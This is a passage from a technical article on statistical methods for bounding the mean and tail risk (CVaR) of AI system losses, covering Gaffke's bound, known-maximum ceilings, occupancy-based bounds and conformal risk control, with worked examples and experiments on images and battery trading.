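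Both proofs allow some kinds of dependence between losses, but not all. Ming and colleagues give an example with two losses in which the distribution of the second depends on the first, although its mean is always 1. The best wealth in hindsight reaches $2 with probability 9/16, but a valid test would allow at most 1/2. A red team that chooses each prompt based on earlier results could create this kind of dependence. It should set its stake before each new loss arrives to keep the original betting argument valid.

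### Stronger lower bounds

Zhu and Duchi propose a second test, based on the binomial distribution. Suppose losses can only be 0 or b. Their mean is then at most m exactly when b occurs with probability at most m/b. If k of the n losses equal b, the exact p-value is the probability that Bin(n, m/b) is at least k. Zhu and Duchi extend this formula to arbitrary non-negative losses and prove that it remains valid.

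The binomial test can give a substantially higher lower bound on the mean than Wang and Zhao's statistic. Suppose 990 of 1,000 agent runs do no damage and the other ten do $10,000 each, so the sample average is $100 a run. At 95% confidence, Wang and Zhao's statistic gives a lower bound of about $41 on the mean damage, while the binomial test gives about $54. If the company's limit is $50 a run, only the binomial test shows that the system exceeds it.

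Neither test is always better. For a sample of six zeros and two fives, Zhu and Duchi report p-values of 0.94 for Wang and Zhao's statistic and 0.50 for the binomial test. For four twos and four threes, the p-values are 0.00077 and 0.00091, respectively. Taking the smaller of two p-values is usually invalid because it gives the analyst two chances to reject, but Zhu and Duchi prove that it is valid for this pair.

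In large samples from a distribution with finite variance, no valid test has more power than the binomial test against small excesses over the limit. Wang and Zhao's test has less power because it rejects at the 5% level only when the sample average is at least about 2.45 standard errors above the limit, although 1.645 would be enough. It therefore rejects a true hypothesis in at most about 0.7% of large samples, when 5% is allowed. If an excess is large enough for the best test to detect it half the time, Wang and Zhao's test detects it only about 21% of the time.

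A third test, which Gaffke proposed in 2005, is stronger than Wang and Zhao's on independent data. The analyst adds one loss of zero to the sample, draws a random set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 (every such set is equally likely) and takes the weighted average. They repeat this many times with fresh weights. The lower bound on the mean is the δ-quantile of the resulting averages. *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, July 2026) proves that the underlying test is valid at every sample size.

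Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (December 2026) showed in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that Gaffke's p-value is never larger than the one from averaged products, which is never larger than Wang and Zhao's. When losses take only two values, Gaffke's p-value agrees with the exact binomial test, so it also gives $54 in the damage example. In both of Zhu and Duchi's small samples, it equals the smaller of their two p-values.

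Gaffke's test is nearly optimal. The same paper constructs a test that is never worse and sometimes better, but describes the improvement as unlikely to matter much in practice. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves a more limited kind of optimality. Any lower bound on the mean ranks the possible samples by the value it gives them, and no valid bound that ranks them the same way as Gaffke's is ever higher than Gaffke's.

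The zero that Gaffke's method adds to the sample is the lowest possible loss. For an upper bound, the analyst adds the highest possible loss instead, as *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) does for losses limited to a known list of values. If losses have no known maximum, the added value is infinite. Every weighted average is then infinite, and so is the upper bound, as the 1956 theorem requires.

### Lower bounds on CVaR

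Any lower bound on the mean is also a lower bound on CVaR. CVaR is also at least Q(β), so a lower confidence bound on that quantile bounds CVaR from below, even when losses can be negative.

The calculation mirrors the one for upper bounds. The j-th largest loss is at or below Q(0.99) exactly when fewer than j losses exceed Q(0.99). Out of 1,000 losses, at most 15 exceed it with probability 95.2% if the loss is continuous, and with at least that probability otherwise. The developer can therefore report the sixteenth-largest loss as a lower bound on CVaR at level 0.99.

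Using several quantiles can raise the lower bound. CVaR averages the quantiles at levels above 0.99. Those in the lower half of this range are at least Q(0.99) and those in the upper half are at least Q(0.995), so CVaR is at least the average of Q(0.99) and Q(0.995). If the developer allows a 2.5% error probability for each quantile, the eighteenth-largest and eleventh-largest losses are lower bounds on Q(0.99) and Q(0.995), respectively. The average of those two losses is then a 95% lower bound on CVaR.

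Which approach works better depends on the sample. In the damage example, the eleventh-, sixteenth- and eighteenth-largest losses are all zero, so the quantile bounds are uninformative, while the bound on the mean shows that CVaR is at least $54. If the worst 2% of outputs all have similar scores, the quantile bounds will be much closer to the true CVaR.

A sample can therefore show that a system is too risky on these measures, but it cannot alone show that the system is safe. Zhu and Duchi suggest that a firm might want to certify that its mean expenditure stays within a budget. Their tests can show that the mean exceeds the budget, but if single expenses have no known limit, no test can confirm from the data alone that the mean is within it.

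A lower bound can also miss a very dangerous system. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 5 and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 5, with a loss of a billion added once in 100,000 outputs. Without the added loss, the system would meet the limit, so a valid test at the 5% level would flag it in at most 5% of samples. The added loss changes the chance of a flag by at most one percentage point. Any valid test will therefore flag the system in at most 6% of samples, even though its true CVaR is about a million.

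## How a known maximum loss makes a tail-average bound possible

A developer who knows the maximum possible loss, B, can certify the mean and CVaR. The sample may still miss a rare loss, but that loss cannot exceed B, so it can raise an average by only a limited amount. Snell and colleagues use this limit to certify every risk measure in the weighted-quantile family.

### From ranked losses to a weighted average

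They begin by bounding the distribution function F from below at every ranked loss. If the loss is continuous, F(X(i)) behaves like the i-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The developer can therefore compute numbers b₁ ≤ ... ≤ bₙ, before seeing any losses, such that with probability at least 1−δ

F(X(i)) ≥ bᵢ for every i at once.

Ties between losses can only raise this probability.

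These inequalities apply only at the ranked losses, so Snell and colleagues assume the worst case between them. They define a distribution function G that stays at bᵢ from X(i) until just before X(i+1), stays at bₙ from X(n) until just before B, and jumps to 1 at B, which places all the remaining probability, 1−bₙ, at the maximum loss. This step, known as conservative completion, comes from *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019).

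The last step is to average the quantiles of G with the weights ψ. Since F is never below G, no quantile of F is above the matching quantile of G. The weights are never negative, so the risk under G is at least the true risk. Written out, with b₀ = 0, the certificate is

R ≤ the sum over i of X(i) × (the weight on levels from bᵢ₋₁ to bᵢ) + B × (the weight on levels above bₙ)

Whenever F stays at or above G, the bound is correct for every ψ simultaneously. An auditor could therefore ask for a different risk measure after seeing the data, and the developer could answer from the same sample without lowering the confidence level.

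Whether a risk measure needs a ceiling on losses depends on the final term of the formula. As with a single quantile, bₙ cannot exceed δ^(1/n), the highest level that can be certified from the sample, which is about 0.997 in the running example. The remaining probability, 1−δ^(1/n), is the unseen mass, here 0.299%. It is the largest probability of a loss above the sample maximum that cannot be ruled out at confidence 1−δ.

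Without a known maximum loss, B is infinite, and the certificate is infinite too unless ψ puts no weight on levels above bₙ. VaR at level β meets this condition when β ≤ bₙ, and an average of quantiles over an interval meets it when the top of the interval is at most bₙ. The mean and CVaR never meet it, because they put weight on levels all the way up to 1 and bₙ is below 1 for every sample size.

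### Using only the largest loss

The simplest version ignores every loss except the sample maximum. Let b = δ^(1/n). With probability at least 1−δ, the quantiles up to level b are at most X(n), and the quantiles above b are at most B in any case. If β ≤ b, averaging from β to 1 gives

CVaR(β) ≤ [(b−β) × X(n) + (1−b) × B] / (1−β)

In the running example, with 1,000 losses, a largest observed loss of 10, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the certificate is 0.701 × 10 + 0.299 × B, where B is the ceiling on losses. That is about 37 if B is 100 and about 306 if B is 1,000. The same calculation works for other risk measures.

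| Risk measure | Weight on the ceiling | Bound if B = 100 | Bound if B = 1,000 | Bound with no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 quantile | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of quantiles from 0.99 to 0.997 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 0.003 | 10.3 | 13.0 | infinite |
| CVaR at 0.90 | 0.030 | 12.7 | 39.6 | infinite |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 0.299 | 36.9 | 306 | infinite |

The unseen mass is 0.299% of all outputs, but it could make up almost a third of the worst 1%.

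For δ = 0.05, the weight on the ceiling is about 3/(n(1−β)), where n(1−β) is the expected number of sampled losses in the tail, here 10. If B is 1,000 and the developer wants the ceiling to add at most 1 to the certificate, they need about 300,000 sampled losses. A ceiling ten times higher requires ten times as many losses.

### The smallest bound any method can report

A better method cannot remove the ceiling term. Let U₀ be the bound that a valid, deterministic method reports when all n losses in the sample are zero. Consider a loss that equals B with probability q ≤ 1−β and 0 otherwise. Its CVaR is qB/(1−β), because a fraction q/(1−β) of the tail equals B and the rest is zero.

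A sample from this distribution consists entirely of zeros with probability (1−q)ⁿ. If q is even slightly below the unseen mass, that probability is greater than δ. The method would then be wrong too often if U₀ were less than qB/(1−β). Letting q rise to the unseen mass gives

U₀ ≥ B × (1−δ^(1/n)) / (1−β)

The simple bound above equals this number when X(n) = 0, so no valid method can improve on it for an all-zero sample. In the running example, the minimum is 0.299B. When the unseen mass is larger than 1−β, the same argument with q = 1−β shows that any valid method must give a bound of B for an all-zero sample. For β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this happens when the sample has 298 or fewer losses.

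A similar argument limits how low a certificate can be when the sampled losses are not all zero. Take any distribution F of non-negative losses and mix in a loss of B with probability 0.00069, so that half of all samples of 1,000 contain no added loss. The CVaR of the mixture is at least 0.069B, so a valid certificate falls below 0.069B in at most 5% of samples from the mixture. The half with no added loss are distributed like samples from F, so the certificate can fall below 0.069B in at most 10% of samples from F. With a ceiling B of 1,000, a valid certificate must therefore be at least 69 in at least 90% of samples, even for a system whose losses never exceed 10.

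### A ceiling for the mean, and a route from there to CVaR

Gaffke's method gives an upper bound on the mean when B is added to the sample in place of zero. This bound matches the minimum for an all-zero sample and also uses the other losses efficiently. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 agent runs do $10,000 of damage each, the 95% upper bound on mean damage is about $169 if no run can do more than $10,000. Raising the ceiling to $1,000,000 raises the upper bound to about $3,100 from the same data but leaves the lower bound at $54.

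With the higher ceiling, an upper bound that used only the largest loss would be about $13,000. Ming and colleagues compared many intervals for bounded means in simulations, and Gaffke's was the shortest every time. They also proved that in large samples it becomes as narrow as the interval from the usual normal approximation. *Exact, narrow and fast* describes the older distribution-free intervals, including Hoeffding's, as valid but wide.

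The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula implies that CVaR is at most t + E[(X−t)+]/(1−β) for any cut-off t, so an upper bound on the mean excess E[(X−t)+] gives an upper bound on CVaR. Because the maximum loss is B, the excess is at most B−t, and Gaffke's bound can be applied to its mean. The resulting certificate for CVaR is valid if the developer fixes t before drawing the sample, perhaps using an earlier pilot.

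For example, let the ceiling be 100 and t = 7, and suppose the four largest of the 1,000 losses are 10, 9, 8 and 8, and the rest are at most 7. Gaffke's method bounds the mean excess at about 0.285, so CVaR is at most 7 + 28.5, or 35.5. The bound from the largest loss alone was 36.9. The improvement is small because the ceiling accounts for most of both bounds.

### Why older bounds return the ceiling

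Statisticians had bounds for CVaR well before 2022, but they use far more of the ceiling than they have to. Brown proved one in 2007 for continuous losses between a known minimum A and a known maximum B. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, restate it. With probability at least 1−δ,

CVaR(β) ≤ the sample's CVaR + (B−A) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / ((1−β)n))

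In the running example, the square root is 1.43. If losses start at zero, the developer would have to add a margin of 1.43B to the sample's CVaR, although the true CVaR is at most B. The margin falls below B only when the sample has more than about 2,000 losses.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, dropped two of Brown's assumptions. The loss need not be continuous, and the developer needs to know only the upper end of its range. Their starting point is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the section on quantiles, which allows the same margin at every level:

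ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With X(n+1) standing for B, and δ at most 0.5, their bound is

CVaR(β) ≤ B − 1/(1−β) × the sum over i from 1 to n of (X(i+1) − X(i)) × (i/n − ε − β)+

The calculation starts at B and subtracts a term for each gap between neighbouring losses, including the gap between the largest loss and the ceiling. A term is zero unless i/n is greater than β + ε. In the running example, ε is 0.0387, so β + ε is 1.0287, while i/n is never more than 1. Every term is therefore zero, so the certificate is B whatever the losses are.

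Pariente and Indelman rewrite the bound in a form that is easier to interpret. If ε is less than 1−β, the certificate is a weighted average of the maximum loss B, with weight ε/(1−β), and the sample's CVaR at the higher level β + ε, with the remaining weight. If ε is at least 1−β, the certificate is B.

The same thing happens in the framework of Snell and colleagues if the developer sets bᵢ = i/n − ε, which is close to what they call the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version. Then bₙ is 0.961, and the construction assigns the ceiling, B, to every level above 0.961. CVaR at 0.99 uses only levels above 0.99, so its bound is also B. The bound drops below B only with about 15,000 or more losses.

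A better formula based on the same inequality would not help, because the problem is the uniform margin ε. In *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, Liang and Luo (2023) considered all distributions on a known range whose distribution function is within a given distance of the sample's. They proved that the one with the highest risk is obtained by lowering the sample's distribution function by that distance everywhere and moving the freed probability to the maximum loss. This holds for CVaR and for any other measure that never falls when losses get larger.

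The table shows how quickly the ceiling's influence shrinks for losses between 0 and B, with β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05. The entries for Brown's bound are the margin added to the sample's CVaR, while those for the other bounds are the ceiling's contribution to the certificate.

| Method | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 1.43B | 0.45B | 0.14B |
| Thomas and Learned-Miller | B | B | 0.39B |
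| Largest loss only | 0.299B | 0.030B | 0.003B |

Brown's margin is proportional to 1/√(1−β), while the weight on the ceiling in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound is proportional to 1/(1−β), which is worse for extreme tails. Their upper bound can be looser than Brown's, as they acknowledge, but it was significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* originally said that its upper bound on CVaR had "no dependence on the upper bound" of the loss and therefore did well when the maximum was large but rarely reached. After a reader, Joe Vincent, noticed the mistake, Thomas corrected it in the paper's errata (2020), since the bound is actually independent of the *lower* end of the range. The original claim could not have been true because a finite upper bound on CVaR that ignored the maximum loss would contradict Bahadur and Savage.

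### Spreading the error over several ranks

The bound from the largest loss treats every quantile between β and b as if it equaled the sample maximum. In a large sample, the maximum can be far above the typical tail loss, so the developer would like to use the second-largest loss, the third-largest and so on.

The uniform margin works poorly here because the levels of the largest losses vary much less than those in the middle. In samples of 1,000, the level of the sample maximum has a standard deviation of about 0.001, compared with about 0.016 for the median. The 1979 Berk–Jones method accounts for this by giving each bᵢ the same probability s of being too high, with s small enough that all n inequalities hold together with probability 1−δ. The top value is then bₙ = s^(1/n).

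Snell and colleagues improve on this for CVaR by leaving out the ranks that don't affect levels above β. This leaves fewer inequalities to satisfy, so s can be larger. In the running example, only the four largest losses remain, and s is about 0.022. The ceiling gets a weight of about 0.38, and the four losses share the other 0.62.

That weight is higher than the 0.299 for the largest loss alone, because the developer has used part of the allowed error on the second-, third- and fourth-largest losses. Whether this gives a lower bound depends on the ceiling. If B is 100, the Berk–Jones bound is at least 40 however low those three losses are, while the largest loss alone gives 36.9. If B is 10 and those three losses are all 7, the Berk–Jones bound is about 8.7, while the largest loss alone gives 10. Berk–Jones does better when losses near the ceiling are common, as they often are for scores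 between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees and actual losses on photographs

Snell and colleagues tested these methods on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labeled for 80 classes of object. A trained model scored each class for each photograph, and the system listed every class that scored above a threshold. The loss was the average of two error rates: the share of present classes that the system missed and the share of absent classes that it wrongly listed. Since neither rate can exceed 1, the maximum loss was 1.

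Each of the 1,000 trials used 500 photographs to choose among 500 thresholds and compute a guarantee, and 1,500 others to measure the actual risk. The trials used δ = 0.05, and β = 0.9 for both VaR and CVaR. The table compares the tightest method for each risk measure with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version.

| Risk measure | Tightest method | Its guarantee | Actual risk | Kolmogorov–Smirnov guarantee | Actual risk |
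|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A betting-based bound | 0.055 | 0.048 | 0.142 | 0.048 |
| VaR | One ranked loss | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.150 |
| CVaR | Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 | 0.971 | 0.228 |

The tightest guarantee exceeded the actual risk by 15% for the mean, 26% for VaR and about 100% for CVaR. The ceiling accounts for much of the excess for CVaR. Snell and colleagues divided an error probability of 0.05 among 500 thresholds, which left 0.0001 for each. At that level, the unseen mass for 500 losses is 1.8%, or 18% of the worst tenth, so no method could have certified a CVaR below 0.18 even if every observed loss had been zero.

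The same arithmetic explains the Kolmogorov–Smirnov result. The uniform margin is about 0.096 at that confidence level, so the ceiling takes up about 96% of the tail average. Snell and colleagues also tested a variant that applied the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality separately at 50 levels and divided the allowed error again. This raised the margin to 0.115, more than the whole tail, so the guarantee was exactly 1 for every threshold. Because the guarantees were identical, the method had no basis for choosing among thresholds and ended up with one whose actual CVaR was 0.5, the same as for a system that listed every class or none.

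None of the CVaR guarantees failed in the 1,000 trials, although the method allows failures in 5%. The method is conservative partly because it divides δ by 500, even though neighbouring thresholds give very similar losses, and partly because it bounds a whole range of quantiles when the developer needs only their average. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) considers the same two kinds of band for language models and makes the second criticism, noting that the bands' true confidence is typically much higher than 1−δ because they do not target a particular ψ.

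### Counting future losses in bins

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a less conservative method that bounds the risk on a batch of m future losses instead of the risk of the whole distribution.

The n ranked calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n+1 bins. The lowest bin runs from the smallest possible loss to X(1), and the highest runs from X(n) to the known maximum loss. Each of the m future losses falls into one bin. Since every ordering of the n+m losses is equally likely, every possible set of counts of future losses per bin has the same probability. For example, two calibration losses and two future losses give three bins and six possible sets of counts, each with probability 1/6.

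For each set of counts, Shi and colleagues move every future loss up to the top of its bin and compute the risk of the resulting batch. The certificate is the smallest number with at least a share 1−δ of these risks at or below it. Larger samples have too many sets of counts to list, so Shi and colleagues draw some at random. Any loss in the highest bin moves up to the ceiling, so the certificate is finite only if the ceiling is finite or if enough sets leave that bin empty.

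They tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, labelling MS-COCO photographs and recognising emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of true labels (or polyp pixels) that the model missed, so the maximum loss was again 1. With 200 calibration losses and batches of 500, they looked for the strictest threshold that would keep the level-0.8 CVaR at or below 0.4 with 90% probability. A more lenient threshold cannot raise this loss, so they could search the thresholds without dividing δ among them.

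Across 1,000 trials per task, they recorded how often the batch met the target and how far its CVaR was from 0.4 on average.

| Task | Target met, Berk–Jones | Target met, occupancy | Average gap, Berk–Jones | Average gap, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 100% | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.120 |
| Photographs | 100% | 95.9% | 0.325 | 0.082 |
| Emotions | 100% | 92.5% | 0.336 | 0.139 |

A smaller gap means the system gives up less usefulness to meet the target. For the photographs, the occupancy method listed an average of 3.3 classes per image, compared with 6.8 for the truncated Berk–Jones bound. A method based on a large-sample approximation met the target in only about 84% of trials.

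A ceiling of 1 adds little to the certificate in this experiment. If all 200 calibration losses were zero, then at 90% confidence, up to six of the 500 future losses could still land in the highest bin. Moving them to the ceiling would add 6/100 to the average of the 100 worst losses, so the certificate would be 0.06. If the loss could be as high as 10, the certificate would be 0.6 and no threshold could meet the target of 0.4. Shi and colleagues also prove that their bound approaches the best possible one as the calibration sample grows, but they assume the density of losses stays above some positive number up to the ceiling. This excludes systems with a wide gap between their usual losses and the worst possible one.

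### A gap in the proof

Shi and colleagues state that their certificate is valid at every sample size, but their proof is incomplete. The sets of counts are equally likely before anyone sees the calibration losses, but not afterwards. For instance, if the calibration losses happen to be low, future losses are more likely to land in the highest bin. In the proof, they rank the sets of counts by the risk they imply and treat every rank as equally likely, even though the ranking depends on the calibration losses.

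The problem appears even with two calibration losses and two future losses. Let all four be uniform between 0 and 1, with the mean as the risk measure and δ = 0.5. According to the proof, the mean of the two future losses, after they move to the tops of their bins, is within the bound with probability at least 50%. A direct calculation gives about 40%. The certificate may still hold, because moving the losses up adds some margin. The failure rate in the experiments stayed within the permitted 10%, but the guarantee still needs a proof.

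Part of that proof exists for the mean. As the batch grows without limit, the occupancy bound on the mean becomes Gaffke's upper bound, which Vlassis and Thomas proved valid. Their theorem does not cover CVaR with a cut-off that depends on the sample. A developer who needs a proven CVaR certificate can fix t in advance and apply Gaffke's bound to the excess losses, as described above.

Anyone implementing the large-batch version should also check the formula, because as printed it gives each future loss the value at the bottom of its bin instead of the top. The formula would then not include the ceiling, so it would produce a finite certificate even for losses with no known maximum, which is impossible.

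### What a batch guarantee covers

The guarantee in Shi and colleagues' experiment limits the average of the 100 worst losses in a batch of 500 outputs, but it doesn't limit the system's long-run CVaR. If a system causes a disaster once in 100,000 outputs, 99.5% of such batches contain no disaster, so a batch can easily meet its target even though the system's long-run CVaR is enormous. A company that runs millions of requests a day needs the long-run figure.

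For a small enough batch, though, the developer does not need a ceiling. In the running example, the largest of the 1,000 calibration losses is 10. If the next batch has m losses, the largest of all 1,000 + m losses is equally likely to be any one of them, so it is in the calibration sample with probability 1,000/(1,000 + m). For a batch of 52, this is just over 95%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence, for any distribution of losses, that none of the next 52 losses will exceed 10, which means that their mean and CVaR will not exceed 10 either. With a 53rd loss, the probability drops just below 95%, and a certificate for the batch's CVaR at 0.99 again depends on the ceiling.

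## How conformal risk control allows for the next, unseen loss

A certificate measures the risk of a finished system. Conformal risk control, introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024), instead adjusts a system until it meets a target. The developer can make the system bolder or more cautious by changing a setting λ, such as the level of predicted harm above which a filter blocks an output. They want the boldest setting at which the expected loss is at most α.

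A 95% certificate is correct for at least 95% of calibration samples, whereas conformal risk control guarantees that the average loss on the next case, taken over draws of both the calibration sample and that case, is at most α.

### The rule and its proof

Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i at setting λ, and suppose that a bolder setting never lowers any loss. The rule picks the largest λ for which

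(L₁(λ) + ... + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α

Suppose the developer of the filter has 1,000 calibration losses, a ceiling of 100 and a target of 0.5. The total allowance is 1,001 × 0.5 = 500.5. The ceiling uses up 100 of it, so the developer can relax the filter until the calibration losses add up to 400.5.

The proof assumes that the n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the developer could see all n+1 cases and chose the boldest setting at which their average loss was at most α, that choice would not depend on the order of the cases. The next case would then be equally likely to be any of the n+1, so its expected loss would be at most α.

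The developer cannot make that choice because the next loss is unknown. Replacing that loss with B cannot lower the sum, so the rule chooses a setting at least as conservative as the ideal one. The next loss is then no higher than it would have been at the ideal setting, so its expected value is still at most α.

A smaller number than B would not do. Take 1,001 cases, of which exactly one causes a loss of B if the filter lets it through and the rest are harmless. Shuffle them and use the first 1,000 for calibration. With probability 1/1,001 the dangerous case comes last and every calibration loss is zero. If the developer responds to an all-zero sample by letting everything through, the expected loss is at least B/1,001. This keeps the promise only if B/(n+1) ≤ α, which is exactly what the rule requires of an all-zero sample. (If the cases are independent, the worst expected loss is about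 37% as large, but it is still proportional to B.)

With an infinite B, the left-hand side of the rule is infinite at every λ, so no setting passes. The developer must then use the most cautious setting, which the theorem assumes is safe and which, for the filter, means blocking everything. In the example, a ceiling of 1,000 has the same effect because it alone exceeds the allowance of 500.5.

When the ceiling is moderate, the rule is only slightly more cautious than it needs to be. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for independent, non-negative losses that have no jump at any particular setting, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1), or about 0.3 in the example with a ceiling of 100. They also show that if bolder settings lower some losses, the rule can fail, with an expected loss arbitrarily close to B.

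*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof into two steps. The first uses the ceiling and the steady rise of the losses to show that the rule is stable, meaning that leaving one case out of the n+1 does not raise the average held-out loss above that of the ideal choice. The second shows that any stable rule meets the target, and it needs no ceiling. For models trained on convex losses with a penalty on large parameters, the paper proves stability even when losses are unbounded. However, the result depends on the average squared slope of the loss, which the data alone cannot bound from above either.

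### Extending the rule to CVaR

In October 2025, Yeh and colleagues extended the rule to CVaR by replacing each loss L with t + (L−t)+/(1−β) for a fixed t. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the average of this new loss is at least the CVaR, so keeping the average below α keeps the CVaR below α too. The rule becomes

t + [(L₁(λ)−t)+ + ... + (Lₙ(λ)−t)+ + (B−t)+] / ((n+1)(1−β)) ≤ α

The transformation multiplies B − t, the ceiling's excess over t, by 1/(1−β), which is 100 at β = 0.99. With 1,000 calibration losses, this adds about 0.10 × (B−t) to the left-hand side. If t and all the losses are zero, the left-hand side is about 0.10B, compared with 0.30B for a 95% certificate.

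The threefold difference comes from what each method guarantees. The certificate has to allow for an unseen probability mass of about 3/n, while the conformal rule allows for one unseen case in n+1. With the same all-zero sample, the certificate's bound would fall to 0.10B only if the developer accepted 63% confidence. The conformal rule still requires about 20,000 calibration cases when the loss ceiling is 1,000, the CVaR target is 5 and t = 0, even if none of those cases causes any loss.

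The developer must choose t without using the calibration losses, because the proof treats those losses and the next one symmetrically, and fitting t to the calibration losses alone would break that symmetry. Suppose an agent may spend up to λ dollars per run. It wastes the full amount in 1% of runs and nothing in the rest, so the CVaR at 0.99 is λ. The developer knows that no run can lose more than λ, but not how often runs waste money.

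If K of the 1,000 calibration runs go wrong, fixing t = 0 gives a spending limit of 10.01α/(K+1), which averages just under α over repeated samples. Fixing t = α gives a limit of exactly α every time. Both choices meet the target. But if the developer looks at each sample and uses whichever t gives the higher limit, the limit averages about 1.12α, which is too high. Yeh and colleagues recommend choosing t on separate data, such as the training set.

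The original rule used the same ceiling B for every setting λ, whereas Yeh and colleagues let the ceiling vary with λ. This works because the proof only needs the next loss at each setting to be at most the ceiling for that setting. In this example, the ceiling is λ itself. An agent with less money to spend cannot lose as much, so a ceiling B(λ) that shrinks with λ leaves more of the allowance for the calibration losses.

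### Tumours and batteries

The first experiment by Yeh and colleagues controls expected loss, not CVaR. A model marks the pixels it classifies as tumour in colonoscopy images, and the loss is the share of true tumour pixels it misses, so B = 1. Of the 2,188 images, 1,450 were for training. Yeh and colleagues split the other 738 ten times into 400 for calibration and 338 for testing. At a target of 1%, the total allowance is 4.01, and the ceiling B uses 1 of that, or about a quarter.

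They compared applying the rule to an existing model with conformal risk training, which also applies the rule within each training batch so that the model learns to mark fewer healthy pixels while meeting the target. After training, they used a fresh calibration sample to set the final threshold.

| Target for missed tumour pixels | Missed, existing model | Healthy pixels marked, existing model | Missed, risk training | Healthy pixels marked, risk training |
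|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 84.1% | 0.8% | 46.5% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 52.4% | 4.9% | 38.5% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 10.6% | 15.2% |

The two averages slightly above 10% are within the variation expected from ten splits. The existing model met the 1% target only by marking most of the healthy tissue as tumour, which would be of little use to a doctor.

The battery experiment does control CVaR. A model forecasts the next day's hourly electricity prices, and an optimizer plans when to charge and discharge a battery. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, scales the whole plan. The loss is the money lost on trading that day. The data cover 2,189 days, with 20% for testing and about 610 days for calibration. Yeh and colleagues tried CVaR targets of 2, 5 and 10 at levels 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Average CVaR on the test days met the target in every case. Risk training improved the average objective (profit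 minus penalties for hard use of the battery) by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with applying the rule to the existing forecaster.

They set the ceiling at 100λ because no loss at full scale had exceeded 100 in their training and validation data, but larger losses could still occur. They deliberately kept days with prices above $500 per megawatt-hour, which an earlier study had removed. The simulated battery can buy half its capacity in an hour, so a bad forecast on such a day could cost it over 250 in that hour alone, before any sales. They also added normally distributed noise to the prices, which has no maximum. The measured results are still valid, but the proof does not cover losses above 100λ.

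The assumed ceiling also restricted trading. At a target of 2 and level 0.99, the ceiling contributes about 16λ when t = 0, so the rule would allow at most 12% of the planned trading even if no calibration day had lost money. At level 0.9, it contributes only about 1.6λ, so the rule would allow the whole plan.

Yeh and colleagues report that their results are not very sensitive to t. However, they tested this partly by changing t by up to 50%, which barely moved it in the six of nine combinations where the best t was close to zero. A larger change, raising t from 0 to 2 at a target of 2 and level 0.9, cut the average gain from 8.6 to 0.7. When t equals the target, the target leaves no room for losses above t, so the ceiling of 100λ must be at most 2 and the battery can carry out only 2% of its plan.

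### What an average promise allows

The bound from Yeh and colleagues contains no δ, and that is the only sense in which it is, as they call it, "certain (as opposed to high-probability)". It holds on average over calibration samples, so unlucky samples still occur but are offset by lucky ones.

For the agent with the spending limit, the average CVaR over calibration samples is just under α when t = 0. But in about 33% of samples, eight or fewer runs go wrong, and the developer sets a limit at least 11% above α. In 2.9% of samples, the limit is more than twice α. The developer cannot tell from the sample that this has happened.

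The same spread appears in real data. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour model on 1,000 images, with a target of missing at most 10% of tumour pixels, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of splits exceeded the target, although some of the spread comes from having only 781 test images.

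For non-negative losses and independent cases, Markov's inequality implies that if the expected loss averages at most α over samples, it reaches 20α in at most 5% of them. This bound is too weak to replace a certificate. In the all-zero example, the rule passes only if the CVaR target is at least 0.10B, and 20 times that is 2B, twice the ceiling.

Guaranteeing a target with high probability makes a method less useful. Angelopoulos tested an image classifier that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, aiming for 90% accuracy on those answers. Conformal risk control gave accuracy slightly below 90%, because this loss does not always rise with the setting, and a version corrected for stability gave accuracy slightly above 90%. A method that guarantees the target with 90% probability was much more cautious than either.

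A guarantee that holds on average over calibration samples suits a hospital group that recalibrates hundreds of scanners separately and cares about the total number of missed tumours. It is a poor fit for a company that calibrates one AI model once and releases it to millions of users, because they all depend on the same calibration sample.

### Recovering the unused allowance

The rule allows for a next loss of B, but the next loss is usually much smaller, so part of the allowance goes unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026) show how to use that part in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*.

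Bai and Ramdas take any n+1 cases, hold out each in turn, apply the rule to the other n and record the loss on the held-out case. A rule keeps the expected loss at or below α for every exchangeable sequence exactly when these n+1 losses never add up to more than (n+1)α. For each possible next case, they compute how far the total falls short of (n+1)α and give that case an equal share of the shortfall. They then choose the least cautious setting at which the loss on every possible next case is at most its old loss plus its share. The total still cannot exceed (n+1)α, so the new rule is valid, and it is never more cautious than the old one.

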